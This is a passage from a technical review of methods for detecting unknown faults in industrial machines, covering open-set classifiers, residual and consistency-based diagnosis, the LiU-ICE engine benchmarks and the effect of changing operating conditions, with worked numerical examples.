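Each of the four tests used the same five known states and one unknown fault. The known faults were a 0.007-inch ball pit, a 0.021-inch ball pit, a 0.014-inch pit in the inner race, and a 0.014-inch pit at 6 o'clock in the outer race. The table gives the AUROC for each unknown fault. ODIN computes a softmax score after slightly altering the input and rescaling the logits.

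| Held-out fault | Softmax | ODIN | Hopfield | Contrastive training + Hopfield | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer race, 6 o'clock, 0.007 in | 0.999 | 0.797 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Ball, 0.014 in | 0.899 | 0.465 | 0.926 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Inner race, 0.021 in | 0.988 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Outer race, 3 o'clock, 0.021 in | 0.913 | 0.438 | 0.970 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.950 | 0.616 | 0.973 | 0.982 | 0.9996 |

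The published table needs two corrections. It gives the proposed method an average of 0.994, which matches the average of the first three faults; the average of all four is 0.982. Because of the same error, it gives the share of unknown windows caught at a 5% false alarm rate as 98.6% instead of 92.4%. The table also labels the faults 3, 7, 9 and 12, while the text numbers them 5 to 8 and lists only eight faults in total. The assignment of results to faults above assumes that the table's columns follow the order of the tests.

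Mahalanobis distance, which needs no contrastive training, did best on every fault. Contrastive training improved the Hopfield score on the ball fault, raising the share caught at a 5% false alarm rate from 69% to 96%, but on the last outer-race fault the share fell from 89% to 74%.

Song and colleagues also used that last fault to illustrate the benefit of their method. Its feature vectors overlapped with those of the inner-race fault before contrastive training and formed a separate cluster afterwards. A separate cluster can still have a high Hopfield score, though. If a prototype lies at (4, 0), a window at (4, 6) scores 4 × 4 + 6 × 0 = 16, the same as a window on the prototype itself. Mahalanobis distance would separate the two windows, but Song and colleagues did not report it on the contrastively trained features, so their results do not show whether better training and a better score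 would work well together.

The second round of training may also matter. Khosla and colleagues froze the network after contrastive training and fitted only a linear classifier to its features. Song and colleagues adjusted the whole network again, which may have partly undone the arrangement produced by the contrastive loss.

The experiment tested only mild novelty, because each unknown fault was another size or position of a known type of damage, and the machine, load and speed never changed. Mahalanobis distance also already scored 0.9996, so a better method could show almost no improvement on this data. A team with a trained classifier should first try Mahalanobis distance on its existing features, and retrain only if held-out faults still go undetected.

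### Made-up unknowns

Another approach trains the network on artificial examples of unfamiliar data. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2023) combined synthetic samples with the contrastive loss in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis via Supervised Contrastive Learning With Negative Out-of-Distribution Data Augmentation*. According to Li, Atoui and Li, Peng and colleagues generated the samples with a method called soft Brownian offset.

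*Out-of-distribution Detection and Generation using Soft Brownian Offset Sampling and Autoencoders* (2021) describes a procedure for generating synthetic out-of-distribution samples. The program picks a known sample at random and moves it in small random steps. After each step, it measures the distance to the nearest known sample, and it stops once that distance exceeds a chosen value. A softness setting lets some samples stop earlier, so that the synthetic points don't all lie at the same distance from the known samples.

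In the small batch above, a synthetic negative with a similarity of 0.7 to the anchor would have a share of 0.24 and push the anchor harder than the outer-race window, whose share would fall to 0.20. The known class then tightens on the side facing the synthetic sample.

The distance d is hard to choose. If it is too small, the synthetic samples overlap with ordinary variation of a known fault that will appear later, and false alarms increase. If it is too large, the network easily separates the synthetic samples from the known faults and learns little. Choosing the direction at random is also a problem, because with 512 features, a displacement of 5 units typically moves a sample only about 0.2 units along any particular direction, including the one in which a real fault would move it.

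Generative models can produce more structured examples, but *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) reports that generated images of unknown classes are often far from realistic and help less on complex data.

Outlier exposure uses real recordings instead, for example from other machines. The network trains on them alongside the known states, with the loss

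L = L_known + α · [−(1/K) Σ_c log p_c(x′)],

where x′ is an outlier, K is the number of known states and α sets the outliers' weight. The second term is smallest when all states have equal probability. With five states, an outlier that receives probabilities of 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 contributes 3.69 before weighting, and one that receives 0.2 for each state contributes 1.61.

Li, Lu and colleagues tested this on small photographs, with outliers from another collection and α = 0.5. Outlier exposure improved detection of most of the unknown sets, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. The network also became less accurate on the known classes, and its accuracy fell by over 10% when the pictures came from other sources or contained distortions.

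This drawback matters for machines whose load and speed vary. A network trained to give low confidence to everything outside its training data may also give low confidence to an inner-race fault at a new load, which it should still recognise. If engineers use outlier exposure, they should keep recordings of known faults under other conditions out of the outlier set, and measure accuracy under those conditions before and after training with it.

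The third option adds an "unknown" class to the classifier and trains that class on outliers. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) points out that a low probability for "unknown" does not by itself confirm a known state. For example, the classifier might give "unknown" a probability of 0.1 and each of five known faults 0.18, so a system should also check the largest probability among the known classes.

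Li, Lu and colleagues tested the extra class on a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble those examples, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. Similarly, an "unknown" class trained on blocked pipes and leaking seals might catch other flow faults in a pump but still label a new kind of bearing damage as a known fault. The extra class suits faults that engineers have listed and can imitate, but offers little protection against other faults.

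### Unlabelled recordings and few labels

Plants usually have far more recordings than labels, and some of the unlabelled recordings may contain the unknown fault. Lou, Atoui and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Neural Network-Based Semi-Supervised Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Marine Machinery Systems*, used such recordings to train an extra class. Their data came from a simulated ship propulsion system at nine speeds. The known states were wear of the propeller, the hull and the gas turbine's compressor, and the unknown state was wear of the turbine itself.

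The method first trains a network on the known states. It then uses features from several layers to compare each unlabelled sample with the known classes, and marks samples that lie too far from every class. It keeps a marked sample only if enough of its six nearest neighbours are marked too, which removes many stray known samples. Finally, it trains a new network with the remaining marked samples as the "unknown" class.

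Across the nine speeds, this network accepted between 0% and 10% of unknown samples as known, while a softmax classifier with a threshold of 0.9 accepted between 57% and 94%. Much of that improvement does not require the extra class. A statistical classifier called UKFD, which had no second round of training, accepted 4% of unknown samples on average, compared with 2% for the new method. The two differed more on known samples, where UKFD classified 85% correctly and the new method 99%.

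The comparison favours the new method because Lou and colleagues trained it on some of the unlabelled samples they used to test it. The method can learn to recognise an unknown fault only if the recordings already contain it, so it is useful for searching a ship's archive after a voyage but not for raising the first alarm. The test also covered only one unknown fault.

This experiment used 70% of the 1,800 samples from each state for training, so labels were not scarce. Wang, Cheng and Yan (2025), in *Marine Fault Diagnosis With Self-Supervised Learning Incorporating Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied the case where labels are scarce, labelling only 5% of their samples. Their network first learns from unlabelled signals by contrastive training, and the labelled samples then train a classifier. The classifier detects new faults using its class probabilities and a separate confidence value.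 Wang et al. report better diagnosis than competing methods in four case studies.

Without labels, the only positive for a window is its own altered copy. In the small batch, the other inner-race windows would become negatives, and training would push the anchor away from them. This makes the known classes less compact, but it also forces the network to represent differences between windows with the same fault, and those differences may later reveal a new fault.

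Unlabelled data can also degrade training with few labels if it contains unknown classes, as Cheng, Li and colleagues note in *An Open-Set Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*. Many semi-supervised methods have the classifier label the unlabelled samples and then train on those labels. If it labels an unknown fault as an inner-race fault, the next round of training reinforces the mistake.

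### Pretrained time-series models

A network trained on many kinds of data might already have features that it could not learn from a single plant's recordings. Several groups now offer general time-series models for this purpose. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring* (Wen and Chen, 2026) compares three of them with small models fitted to the target equipment.

The first test used simulated data from 100 jet engines run until failure. The models had to separate the last 30 cycles before failure from earlier operation. A small autoencoder fitted to 512 windows of normal operation reached an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.731 for the pretrained model MOMENT, used without further training. The second test used sound recordings of pumps. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, reached an AUROC of 0.694, compared with 0.550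 for MOMENT. With thresholds set on normal data, the support vector machine detected 59% of the abnormal pump recordings, while MOMENT detected 13%.

Pretraining did help to forecast the electricity use of buildings, where the pretrained model TimesFM had the smallest errors. Detecting artificial disturbances by comparing the data with its forecasts gave an AUROC of 0.724, compared with 0.704 for the best fitted model. The fitted model did slightly better on a measure that gives more weight to false alarms when disturbances are rare. The building data contained no labelled equipment faults.

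The small models were also faster and took up less storage. On the same graphics processor, MOMENT took 13.4 milliseconds per engine window and the autoencoder took 0.3. MOMENT's file was about 138 megabytes, roughly 10,000 times as large as the autoencoder's. Wen and Chen tested small versions of two of the three pretrained models and adapted none of the three to the equipment, so the results do not rule out gains from larger models or further training. They also did not test a classifier that must name known faults and reject new ones.

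Pretraining on similar machines may be more useful. *UniFault* (2025) presents a model pretrained on ten bearing datasets, which cover many fault types, machines and operating conditions. With such broad pretraining data, a fault that engineers withhold from the classifier to test it may still have appeared in pretraining. Li, Lu and colleagues compared 54 image networks and found that detection improved sharply when pretraining had included images of the supposedly unknown classes, although accuracy on the known classes barely changed. This exposure is an advantage in a working plant, but a fair test of an unforeseen fault has to exclude that fault from pretraining as well.

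## Using a model of normal behaviour to catch unlabelled faults

Engineers can also look for unknown faults without labelled examples, because every running plant produces recordings of normal operation. They use these recordings to train a model that predicts each signal from the others, then monitor the residual, which is the measured value minus the predicted one. On an engine, for example, the model might predict intake manifold pressure from throttle position and air flow. If it predicts 60 kilopascals and the sensor reads 51, the residual is −9 kilopascals. A large residual can reveal a fault that nobody has recorded or labelled, but identifying the fault takes more information.

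Engineers traditionally derived models of normal behaviour from physics. In *Data-driven Residual Generation for Early Fault Detection with Limited Data*, Khorasgani, Farahat and Gupta (2021) argue that building a highly accurate physical model and keeping it up to date isn't feasible for many complex systems. They generate residuals from normal operating data instead. An autoencoder trained on normal data works similarly, since its reconstruction error combines the residuals of all signals.

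### Fault signatures

Suppose three flow meters sit along one pipe and normally agree to within 3 litres a minute. Three residuals compare their readings y₁, y₂ and y₃ in pairs:

r₁ = y₁ − y₂, r₂ = y₁ − y₃, r₃ = y₂ − y₃

An error in one meter changes the two residuals that contain it. With 1 for a residual larger than 3 litres a minute in either direction and 0 for a smaller one, the known faults have these patterns:

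| Known fault | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in meter 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Error in meter 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Error in meter 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Engineers call such a table a fault signature matrix. They design each residual to be sensitive to some faults and insensitive to others (*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, 2025).

Readings of 100, 92 and 80 give the pattern 111, which matches no row. Two meters may be wrong, or the pipe may have two leaks. The system can therefore report "unknown or multiple faults" without a recording of either case.

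A single leak between meters 1 and 2 is harder to recognise. If it drains 8 litres a minute, the meters read 100, 92 and 92. The pattern is 110, so the system diagnoses a fault in meter 1, and a mechanic who trusts the diagnosis will replace a working meter while the pipe keeps leaking. The same readings occur when 92 litres a minute flow through an intact pipe and meter 1 reads 8 too high, so no method can separate the two cases from these readings alone. The sign of the residual rules out a leak only when meter 1 reads lower than the others, because a leak cannot cause that.

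Adding residuals increases the number of patterns that no listed fault produces. Ten residuals have 1,024 possible patterns, and a list of 20 faults may produce only 20 of them. But an unlisted fault's pattern is not random, because a fault close to a listed one in the machine will often disturb the same residuals.

### Consistency-based diagnosis and the unknown mode

Reiter (1987) gave this kind of reasoning a formal basis, which he called diagnosis from first principles. It uses only a description of the system and an observation of its behaviour. If the two conflict, the task is to find components whose abnormal behaviour would explain the conflict. A set Δ of components is a possible diagnosis if the following statements can all be true together:

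- the description of how the system works when its components are normal
- the observed readings
- every component in Δ is abnormal, and every other component is normal.

Programs usually look for minimal diagnoses, from which no component can be removed. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) contrasts this approach, called consistency-based diagnosis, with methods that need a model of each possible fault.

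*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a program built on the same idea, the General Diagnostic Engine. For the pipe, its list of components would be the three meters and the two sections of pipe between them. With readings of 100, 92 and 92, the large r₁ means that meter 1, meter 2 or the first section is faulty. The large r₂ means that meter 1, meter 3 or one of the sections is faulty. A fault in meter 1 alone or in the first section alone would explain both residuals. So would faults in both meter 2 and meter 3, or in both meter 2 and the second section.

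The leak is now among the possible answers, although nobody has recorded or modelled one. The engineer only had to list the pipe as something that can fail. For the readings 100, 92 and 80, no single faulty component explains all three residuals, so at least two components are faulty or the cause is outside the list.

Knowledge of particular faults can narrow the answer further. *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (de Kleer and Williams, 1989) gives each component several behaviour modes with different probabilities. A flow meter's modes might be "working", "stuck at one value" and "unknown". The unknown mode has a low probability and makes no prediction, so no observation can contradict it. If meter 1 swings between 100 and 110 while the others stay at 92, its readings contradict both "working" and "stuck", which leaves only "unknown". *Hybrid Diagnosis with Unknown Behavioral Modes* (Hofbaur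 and Williams, 2002) extends the unknown mode to hybrid systems, which combine continuous behaviour with discrete switches.

An unknown mode belongs to a particular component, so the diagnosis can locate a fault without identifying it. This helps a mechanic more than a classifier's "none of these". *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (Jung, 2019) also finds the likely location of faults missing from the training data, using the structure of a physical model together with neural-network residuals.

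### Comparing batches of residuals with known faults

Reducing each residual to 0 or 1 discards its size, sign and variation. Lundgren and Jung keep this information. Their four residuals come from recurrent neural networks that predict an engine's sensor readings. They divide the residuals into batches of 50 to 300 samples and describe each batch p by a four-dimensional normal distribution with mean μₚ and covariance Σₚ. They then compare it with each training batch q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

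K(p‖q) = ½ [tr(Σ_q⁻¹Σₚ) + (μ_q − μₚ)ᵀ Σ_q⁻¹ (μ_q − μₚ) − 4 + log(det Σ_q / det Σₚ)]

The distance Dⱼ(p) from a batch to class j is the smallest divergence from any training batch of that class. Each class has its own threshold Jⱼ. To set it, Lundgren and Jung measure how far each training batch lies from the nearest other batch of its class, and choose the value that about 5% of these distances exceed. The diagnosis then follows three rules:

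1. If the distance to the normal class is within its threshold, report "no fault".
2. Otherwise, report every known fault whose distance is within its threshold.
3. If no known class is close enough, report "unknown fault".

An example with one residual shows why the variation matters. Suppose the nearest normal batch has a mean of 0, the nearest leak batch has a mean of 5, both have a standard deviation of 2, and the divergence threshold for each class is 2. A new batch with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 has a divergence of 4.5 from normal and 0.125 from the leak, so the system reports a leak. Another batch with the same mean but a standard deviation of 6 has a divergence of 7.4 from normal and 3.0 from the leak. Both exceed the threshold, so the system reports an unknown fault. A comparison of means alone would treat the two batches alike.

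Lundgren and Jung tested the method on the Volvo engine with 24 fault runs and two fault-free runs. The next table shows the percentage of 50-sample batches in which the method detected a sensor fault after they removed the most extreme 10% of samples from each batch.

| Faulty sensor | 20% too low | 5% too low | 5% too high | 15% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercooler pressure | 99.0 | 95.5 | 86.9 | 100 |
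| Manifold pressure | 100 | 51.7 | 60.9 | 89.3 |
| Air flow | 83.7 | 45.3 | 28.3 | 50.7 |

The method detected a 4-millimetre leak in 66% of batches and a 6-millimetre leak in 85%. It flagged between 1% and 2% of fault-free batches. These figures are probably optimistic for a new drive, because Lundgren and Jung assigned batches to training and validation at random. A validation batch may therefore have been recorded moments after a training batch from the same run.

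The researchers imitated an unknown fault by leaving out the model of one fault and checking whether the system rejected the remaining classes. When the intercooler sensor fault was the unknown, the system rejected the normal class in more than 80% of batches at every fault size, and usually rejected the other known faults too. When the leak was the unknown, it rejected the other faults better overall than a one-class support vector machine. The support vector machine was better at detecting that something was wrong, but often could not rule out a manifold pressure sensor fault.

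Lundgren and Jung report the rejection rate for each class separately, but these rates don't determine how often the system answers "unknown". If the system rejects each of three fault classes in 90% of batches, it may reject all three in anywhere from 70% to 90% of them.

They also point out that a batch covered by rule 3 may come from a new fault, or from a known fault in a form missing from the training data, such as a larger sensor error. This distinction matters for the contests held on the same engine.

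### The LiU-ICE benchmark

*The LiU-ICE Benchmark* (Jung, Frisk and Krysander, 2024) provides data from the engine and a model of its air path. The model has 94 equations and 90 unknown variables, but no parameter values. The four extra equations can be used to check measurements against each other. A group of equations with one more equation than unknowns can supply a residual once a network or a fitted formula replaces the missing parameters. In theory, the model's structure allows a diagnosis system to detect all four faults and tell them apart.

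For a contest in 2024, participants received eight runs of about half an hour each, or four hours of data. One was fault-free, and each of the others contained a fault that began after about two minutes. The test set had 17 further runs, about 8.5 hours, with these faults:

| Fault | In the training data | Only in the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Intercooler pressure sensor | −10%, +10% | −20%, −15%, −5%, +5%, +15% |
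| Manifold pressure sensor | −20%, −10% | −15%, −5%, +5%, +10%, +15% |
| Air-flow sensor | +5%, +10% | −20%, −15%, −10%, −5%, +15% |
| Manifold leak | 6 mm | 4 mm |

Jung and colleagues compared the six solutions on the test runs. In the table below, the false alarm rate is the share of fault-free samples that a system flagged as faulty, and the last column covers only faults that the system detected. All values are percentages.

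| Team and main method | False alarm rate | Faulty samples detected | True fault ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Residuals from small networks, then a classifier | 7.8 | 87.3 | 50.1 |
| 2. Continuously refitted equations, then the divergence test | 0.0 | 83.1 | 85.5 |
| 3. Divergence between windows of raw signals | 41.6 | 84.5 | 48.8 |
| 4. Neuro-fuzzy models with an alarm counter | 0.1 | 97.2 | 68.0 |
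| 5. Deep network trained on fault labels | 69.5 | 87.4 | 37.2 |
| 6. Two autoencoders with classifiers | 63.8 | 78.6 | 42.3 |

Most of the differences between the systems don't show in their detection rates. Team 5 detected slightly more faulty samples than team 2, but it also flagged more than two-thirds of the fault-free ones. Team 2 both detected and correctly named about 71% of the faulty samples, team 4 about 66%, and the others at most about 44%. These approximate shares come from multiplying the last two columns.

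To recognise a given fault, Teams 2 and 4 each trained a model on runs without that fault and looked for data that did not fit the model. The other four teams learned what each fault looked like from one or two recorded sizes. This approach works badly when a sensor errs in a new direction. For instance, Team 1 identified the manifold sensor fault well when the error had the same sign as in training, but poorly when it had the opposite sign. A comparison of six systems that differ in many other ways cannot prove that modelling a fault's absence is better, but the result is consistent with the reasoning behind residuals.

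Team 2 also chose unusual residuals. It continuously refitted four short equations, such as one that predicts intercooler pressure from throttle position, and monitored the fitted coefficients instead of the prediction errors. Jung and colleagues suggest that this could make features less sensitive to weather and air pressure while keeping them sensitive to faults. The perfect false alarm rate should still be treated with caution, because the test runs contain only about an hour of fault-free driving. When team 2 held out the fault-free run from training, its system classified 91% of that run correctly.

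### The 2025 contest

In a second contest on the engine, held in 2025, all the training runs followed one standard driving cycle, while the final test used city driving. *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*, by Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, describes the winning system. An autoencoder trained on normal data flags unusual samples. A filter raises the alarm when at least 80% of the samples in the last seven seconds are flagged, then keeps it on for the rest of the run. Four small networks, whose inputs are determined by the engine model's structure, supply residuals to a classifier trained on labelled faults.

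On the runs supplied for development, the system detected 87% of faulty samples without a false alarm. In city driving, it detected 100%, but its average false alarm rate was 52.6%, and on fault-free driving the rate was 91.3%. The 100% detection rate means little because the alarm stays on once triggered, so a false alarm before the fault begins counts as a detection afterwards.

Pill, Jung and colleagues, in *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks*, give the scoring formula:

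score = [(1 − false alarm rate) + detection rate + isolation accuracy] / 3

Isolation accuracy is the average probability that the system assigns to the true fault after detecting that fault. The winner's isolation accuracy was 66.2% and its total score was 71.2%, while the runner-up's total score was 60.5%. A system with the winner's isolation accuracy that always raised the alarm would have scored 55.4%.

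### Whether the contests tested unknown faults

Neither contest tested an unknown fault mode on the engine, so "unknown" was never the right answer. The 2024 evaluation still measured how often a system ranked "unknown" first after detecting a fault, because Jung and colleagues consider that answer preferable to naming the wrong fault. Team 4 usually either named the right fault or answered "unknown", which is a safer failure than naming the wrong sensor.

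The 2025 formula has no separate term for "unknown". The engine test again used only listed faults, so giving probability to "unknown" could only lower the score. The winning system outputs "unknown" if none of the four faults has a probability above 35%. The highest of four probabilities that add up to 1 is always at least 25%, so the rule applies only when the classifier is almost undecided. Like Chow's rule, it detects ambiguity, and a new fault that strongly resembles one known fault will not be flagged. Coursey and colleagues leave a test on new fault types to future work.

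An unseen fault size is different from an unseen fault mode. The system should still identify the manifold sensor as faulty when the sensor errs in a new direction. A blocked air filter is not on the list, so the system should label it "unknown". A system can handle new sizes by widening its known classes, but this may make it worse at detecting new modes. The contest results therefore show how well the systems handle new sizes and a new driving cycle, but not how often they would classify a new fault mode as a known one.

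Another benchmark in the 2025 competition, LUMEN, does include this test. It simulates a rocket engine with 21 known faults and adds others that participants do not know in advance. If the symptoms of such a fault differ from those of the known faults, the correct answer is "unknown".

### When residuals fail

Small faults are easy to miss when the model is inaccurate. If its prediction errors have a standard deviation of 4% and the threshold is three standard deviations, or 12%, a 10% sensor error will usually stay below the threshold. Learned models can also vary from one training run to the next. When Team 1 repeated its training ten times after the contest, the results differed markedly.

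A more accurate model of normal behaviour does not always detect faults better. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied residuals from industrial control systems under cyberattack. Additional training reduced one model's prediction error on normal data by 27%. Its average precision, which measures how well a score ranks attacks ahead of normal operation, fell from 0.573 to 0.452 when they recalculated the normal range of the residuals for the new model, but rose to 0.593 when they kept the old range.

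Feedback can hide a fault or spread its effects. Suppose a controller holds the manifold pressure at 60 kilopascals and the sensor starts to read 10% too low. The controller raises the true pressure to 66.7 kilopascals, and the sensor reads 60 again. A residual that compares the reading with the target stays at zero, but one that predicts the reading from the air flow can still reveal the fault. When a fault's effects spread, it can be hard to tell from other faults. The structural analysis had found all four faults separable, but when team 1 used a graph of causes and effects to choose its residuals, every candidate was sensitive to every fault, so the patterns could not separate the faults. The team attributed this to feedback loops and connections between parts of the engine.

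Drift changes normal behaviour. Jung and colleagues think differences in air pressure and temperature between runs caused many of the false alarms in the 2024 contest. Shi and colleagues measured a more extreme case on SWaT, a water-treatment test bed. For each detector, they computed the squared Mahalanobis distance of its residuals from normal training data, and set a threshold that 1% of that data exceeded. About 80% of later normal time points also exceeded the threshold for four of the five detectors, but only 1.3% did for the fifth.

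Engineers can update the normal range from recent data, but a persistent fault may then become part of that range. Shi and colleagues tested this approach on 15 combinations of detector and test bed, using a moving 12-hour window that they stopped updating while alarms were frequent. Updating the range raised one detector's AUROC from 0.450 to 0.785 on WADI, a water-distribution test bed, but lowered another's from 0.887 to 0.518 on SWaT, where one attack lasted ten hours.

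Updating every combination raised the average AUROC from 0.751 to 0.759. Updating only the combinations whose residuals had stayed far above their normal level for most of the recording raised it to 0.809. However, selecting those combinations required the whole recording, which isn't available while a plant is running, and the rule did not transfer reliably to a set of short chemical batches.

Some faults leave every monitored relation intact. A leak downstream of the last flow meter changes none of the three residuals, and neither does an identical calibration error in all three meters. Kuhn and de Kleer's *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models* describes another case, in which each component meets its specification but their interaction makes the system fail. Testing each component against its own model would then find nothing wrong. To detect such faults, engineers need a measurement or relation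 that the fault changes, such as the level in the tank that the leaking pipe feeds.

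## Telling a new fault from a new operating condition

A detector for unknown faults should react to a new fault and ignore a new load or speed, but both kinds of change move the measurements away from the training data. When a load change moves them further than a small fault does, any single threshold low enough to detect the fault will also raise a false alarm for the load change.

For vibration signals, speed usually matters more than load, because it changes how often impacts recur, while load mainly changes their strength. Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two on a gearbox in *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis*. They trained a network on two steady conditions and tested it on recordings that switched between them. When the speed switched between 2,000 and 1,500 revolutions per minute, the network diagnosed a broken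 tooth with an average accuracy of 80%. When the load changed by the same proportion, from 20 to 15 newton-metres, accuracy was 100%. Fitting a new classifier to the same network's features raised the 80% to 95%. The features therefore contained information about the fault, but the first classifier had probably relied too much on signs of a particular speed.

### One health state in two clusters

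Suppose a network produces two features for a pump. Healthy samples centre on (0, 0) at half load and on (10, 0) at full load, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A detector that treats all healthy samples as one group puts its centre at (5, 0), where there are no healthy samples. To accept 95% of them, it needs a radius of about 6.7.

A new fault with features at (5, 0) then has a distance of zero, so it looks more familiar than the healthy samples. Mahalanobis distance fitted to all the healthy data together has the same problem because it has the same centre.

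With a separate centre for each load, a radius of 2.45 is enough to accept 95% of each cluster. The fault is 5 units from each centre, so the detector rejects it. The total accepted area also shrinks by almost three-quarters.

### Finding the clusters automatically

Li and colleagues apply this idea to every health state. Their training data have no labels for the operating mode, but the method needs to know the number of modes, M. It works as follows:

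1. Train a network on the health states, and keep the training samples that it classifies correctly.
2. Split the samples of each state into M clusters with k-means++. This algorithm starts from centres that are usually far apart, assigns each sample to the nearest one and moves each centre to the average of its samples, repeating the last two steps until the centres settle.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of each cluster, and the Mahalanobis distance from each sample to its own cluster.
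4. Fit a curve to the largest distances in each cluster, which converts any distance into a probability of rejection.

An extra term in the training loss pulls samples towards their cluster centres. The classifier first assigns each new window to a state. The system then finds the nearest cluster of that state and labels the window "unknown" if the rejection probability is too high.

Li and colleagues tested the method on six pairs of modes of the Tennessee Eastman process, with 13 known states and three unknown faults, tested one at a time. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six pairs. The middle column shows their method without the clustering.

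| Unknown fault | Softmax | One centre per state | One centre per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of feed A | 93.8 | 96.7 | 98.0 |
| Random variation in the condenser's cooling-water temperature | 83.0 | 88.4 | 98.3 |
| Fault 20, originally listed without a cause | 71.8 | 84.8 | 97.8 |
| Average | 82.9 | 89.9 | 98.0 |

Clustering therefore accounts for about 8 of the 15 percentage points between softmax and the full method. The benefit varies widely, and in six of the 18 tests a single centre did slightly better. In the worst test, which combined fault 20 with two modes that differ only in production rate, a single centre reached 56.5%. The test data contain every sample of the unknown fault but only a tenth of the samples from each known state. If all states have equally many samples, a system that names every known sample correctly and accepts every unknown one scores 1.3/2.3, or 56.5%.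 The single centre therefore seems to have accepted almost every sample of the fault, as in the pump example.

Li and colleagues report a false acceptance rate of 1.3% for their method and average rates above 50% for the six scores they compared it with. A rate above 50% looks too high for softmax. Unknown samples make up about 43% of the test data, so even if all of softmax's errors were false acceptances, its rate would be only about 39%.

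They also tested the method on a real laboratory rig with a heating loop and a cooling loop. The unknown fault was a blocked pump in one test and a blocked pipe in the other. Softmax averaged 22.8% accuracy, and the new method averaged 99.7%. But ViM, which does not model the modes separately, reached 99.5%, so the rig results provide little evidence that clustering helps. ViM did much worse on the simulated plant, where it averaged 73.9%.

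In all these tests, the number of modes was correct and the test modes were the same as the training modes. The pump example shows two remaining problems. If a fault at full load moves the features to (0, 0), the method accepts it as healthy operation at half load, because it doesn't check the actual load. A healthy pump at three-quarter load may also have features at (5, 0), the same as the new fault, and no rule based on the features alone can separate the two.

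### Loads missing from the training data

Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction*, measured how a detector performs at loads absent from its training data. They used recordings of vibration, temperature and motor current from a motor-driven test rig at loads of 0, 2 and 4 newton-metres. The faults were bearing damage, misalignment and imbalance. Their network, trained only on healthy data, predicts one type of signal from the other two, and the prediction error is the anomaly score.

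The next table shows the results at 2 newton-metres. It includes approximate false alarm rates, which the study does not report, calculated from the study's accuracy, precision and recall.

| Loads in the training data (newton-metres) | Accuracy | Faulty windows detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 and 4 | 98.9% | 100% | about 25% |
| 0 and 4 | 94.1% | 98.3% | about 25% |
| 0 only | 83.3% | 99.5% | about 89% |

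Most of the errors in every row were false alarms. They are hard to see in the accuracy because most of the test windows are faulty. The first drop in accuracy also exaggerates the effect of leaving the 2 newton-metre load out of training, because the test then includes all of the healthy windows at that load instead of only a fifth. The same false alarm rate therefore produces more errors.

The scores still separated healthy from faulty windows well at any one load. With only the zero-load data in training, the AUROC was at least 0.97 at each load, but fell to 0.87 when Jensen and colleagues pooled the three loads. On another motor, the AUROC was between 0.86 and 1.00 at each of 14 speeds, but only 0.68 with all speeds pooled. The scores of healthy windows shift with the operating condition, so one threshold cannot suit every condition.

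Jensen and colleagues keep a running mean and standard deviation of the healthy scores for each load. The system raises an alarm when a score is far above the mean, and updates the mean only with scores below a second, lower limit. The lower limit prevents a fault from becoming part of the normal range, but it can also prevent the system from learning a new load.

Suppose the initial mean score is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1. In the zero-load experiment, the alarm limit for new loads was 7 standard deviations above the mean and the update limit was 2 standard deviations above it, so these limits would be 1.7 and 1.2. If healthy windows at the new load score about 2, they all raise alarms and none updates the mean, which may explain the 89% false alarm rate.

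The method assumes that the load is known, that it takes only a few fixed values, and that the machine is healthy just after each change in load. The last assumption is risky because a higher load can itself cause a fault.

New loads can also cause missed faults. On a third machine, an induction motor, the method detected 86% of full-load windows with one broken rotor bar when the training data covered all loads, but 58% when the data covered only zero and quarter load. It still detected every window with four broken bars.

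Sound recordings show the same shift in scores. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which participants receive 990 normal recordings of a machine in one condition and only 10 in another. A single threshold has to work for both. For one machine, the organisers' simple autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.76 when they compared faults with normal sounds from the first condition, but 0.38 with normal sounds from the second. Normal sounds from the second condition therefore usually scored as more abnormal than real faults. The AUROC for the second condition was below 0.5 for four of the seven machines.

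### New faults under new conditions

In a working plant, a new fault may occur while the machine runs in a new operating condition. Open-set domain generalisation is the task of handling both changes at once. The classifier trains on known faults in some conditions, and must then recognise those faults and reject new ones in a condition absent from training.

*Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* applies the two distance rules described earlier, a limit of 3 standard deviations and a limit on the distance ratio, to this task. Both rules use class averages from the training condition. If a new load moves a healthy window by 5 standard deviations, the first rule rejects it, even if it passes the second. The method therefore works only if the features barely change with the condition. To keep them stable, the network's first layer uses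 short wave-shaped filters with adjustable frequencies, and a later step gives more weight to the most informative frequency bands.

The study measures success with the H-score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on known classes, K, and the share of unknown samples rejected, U:

H = 2KU / (K + U)

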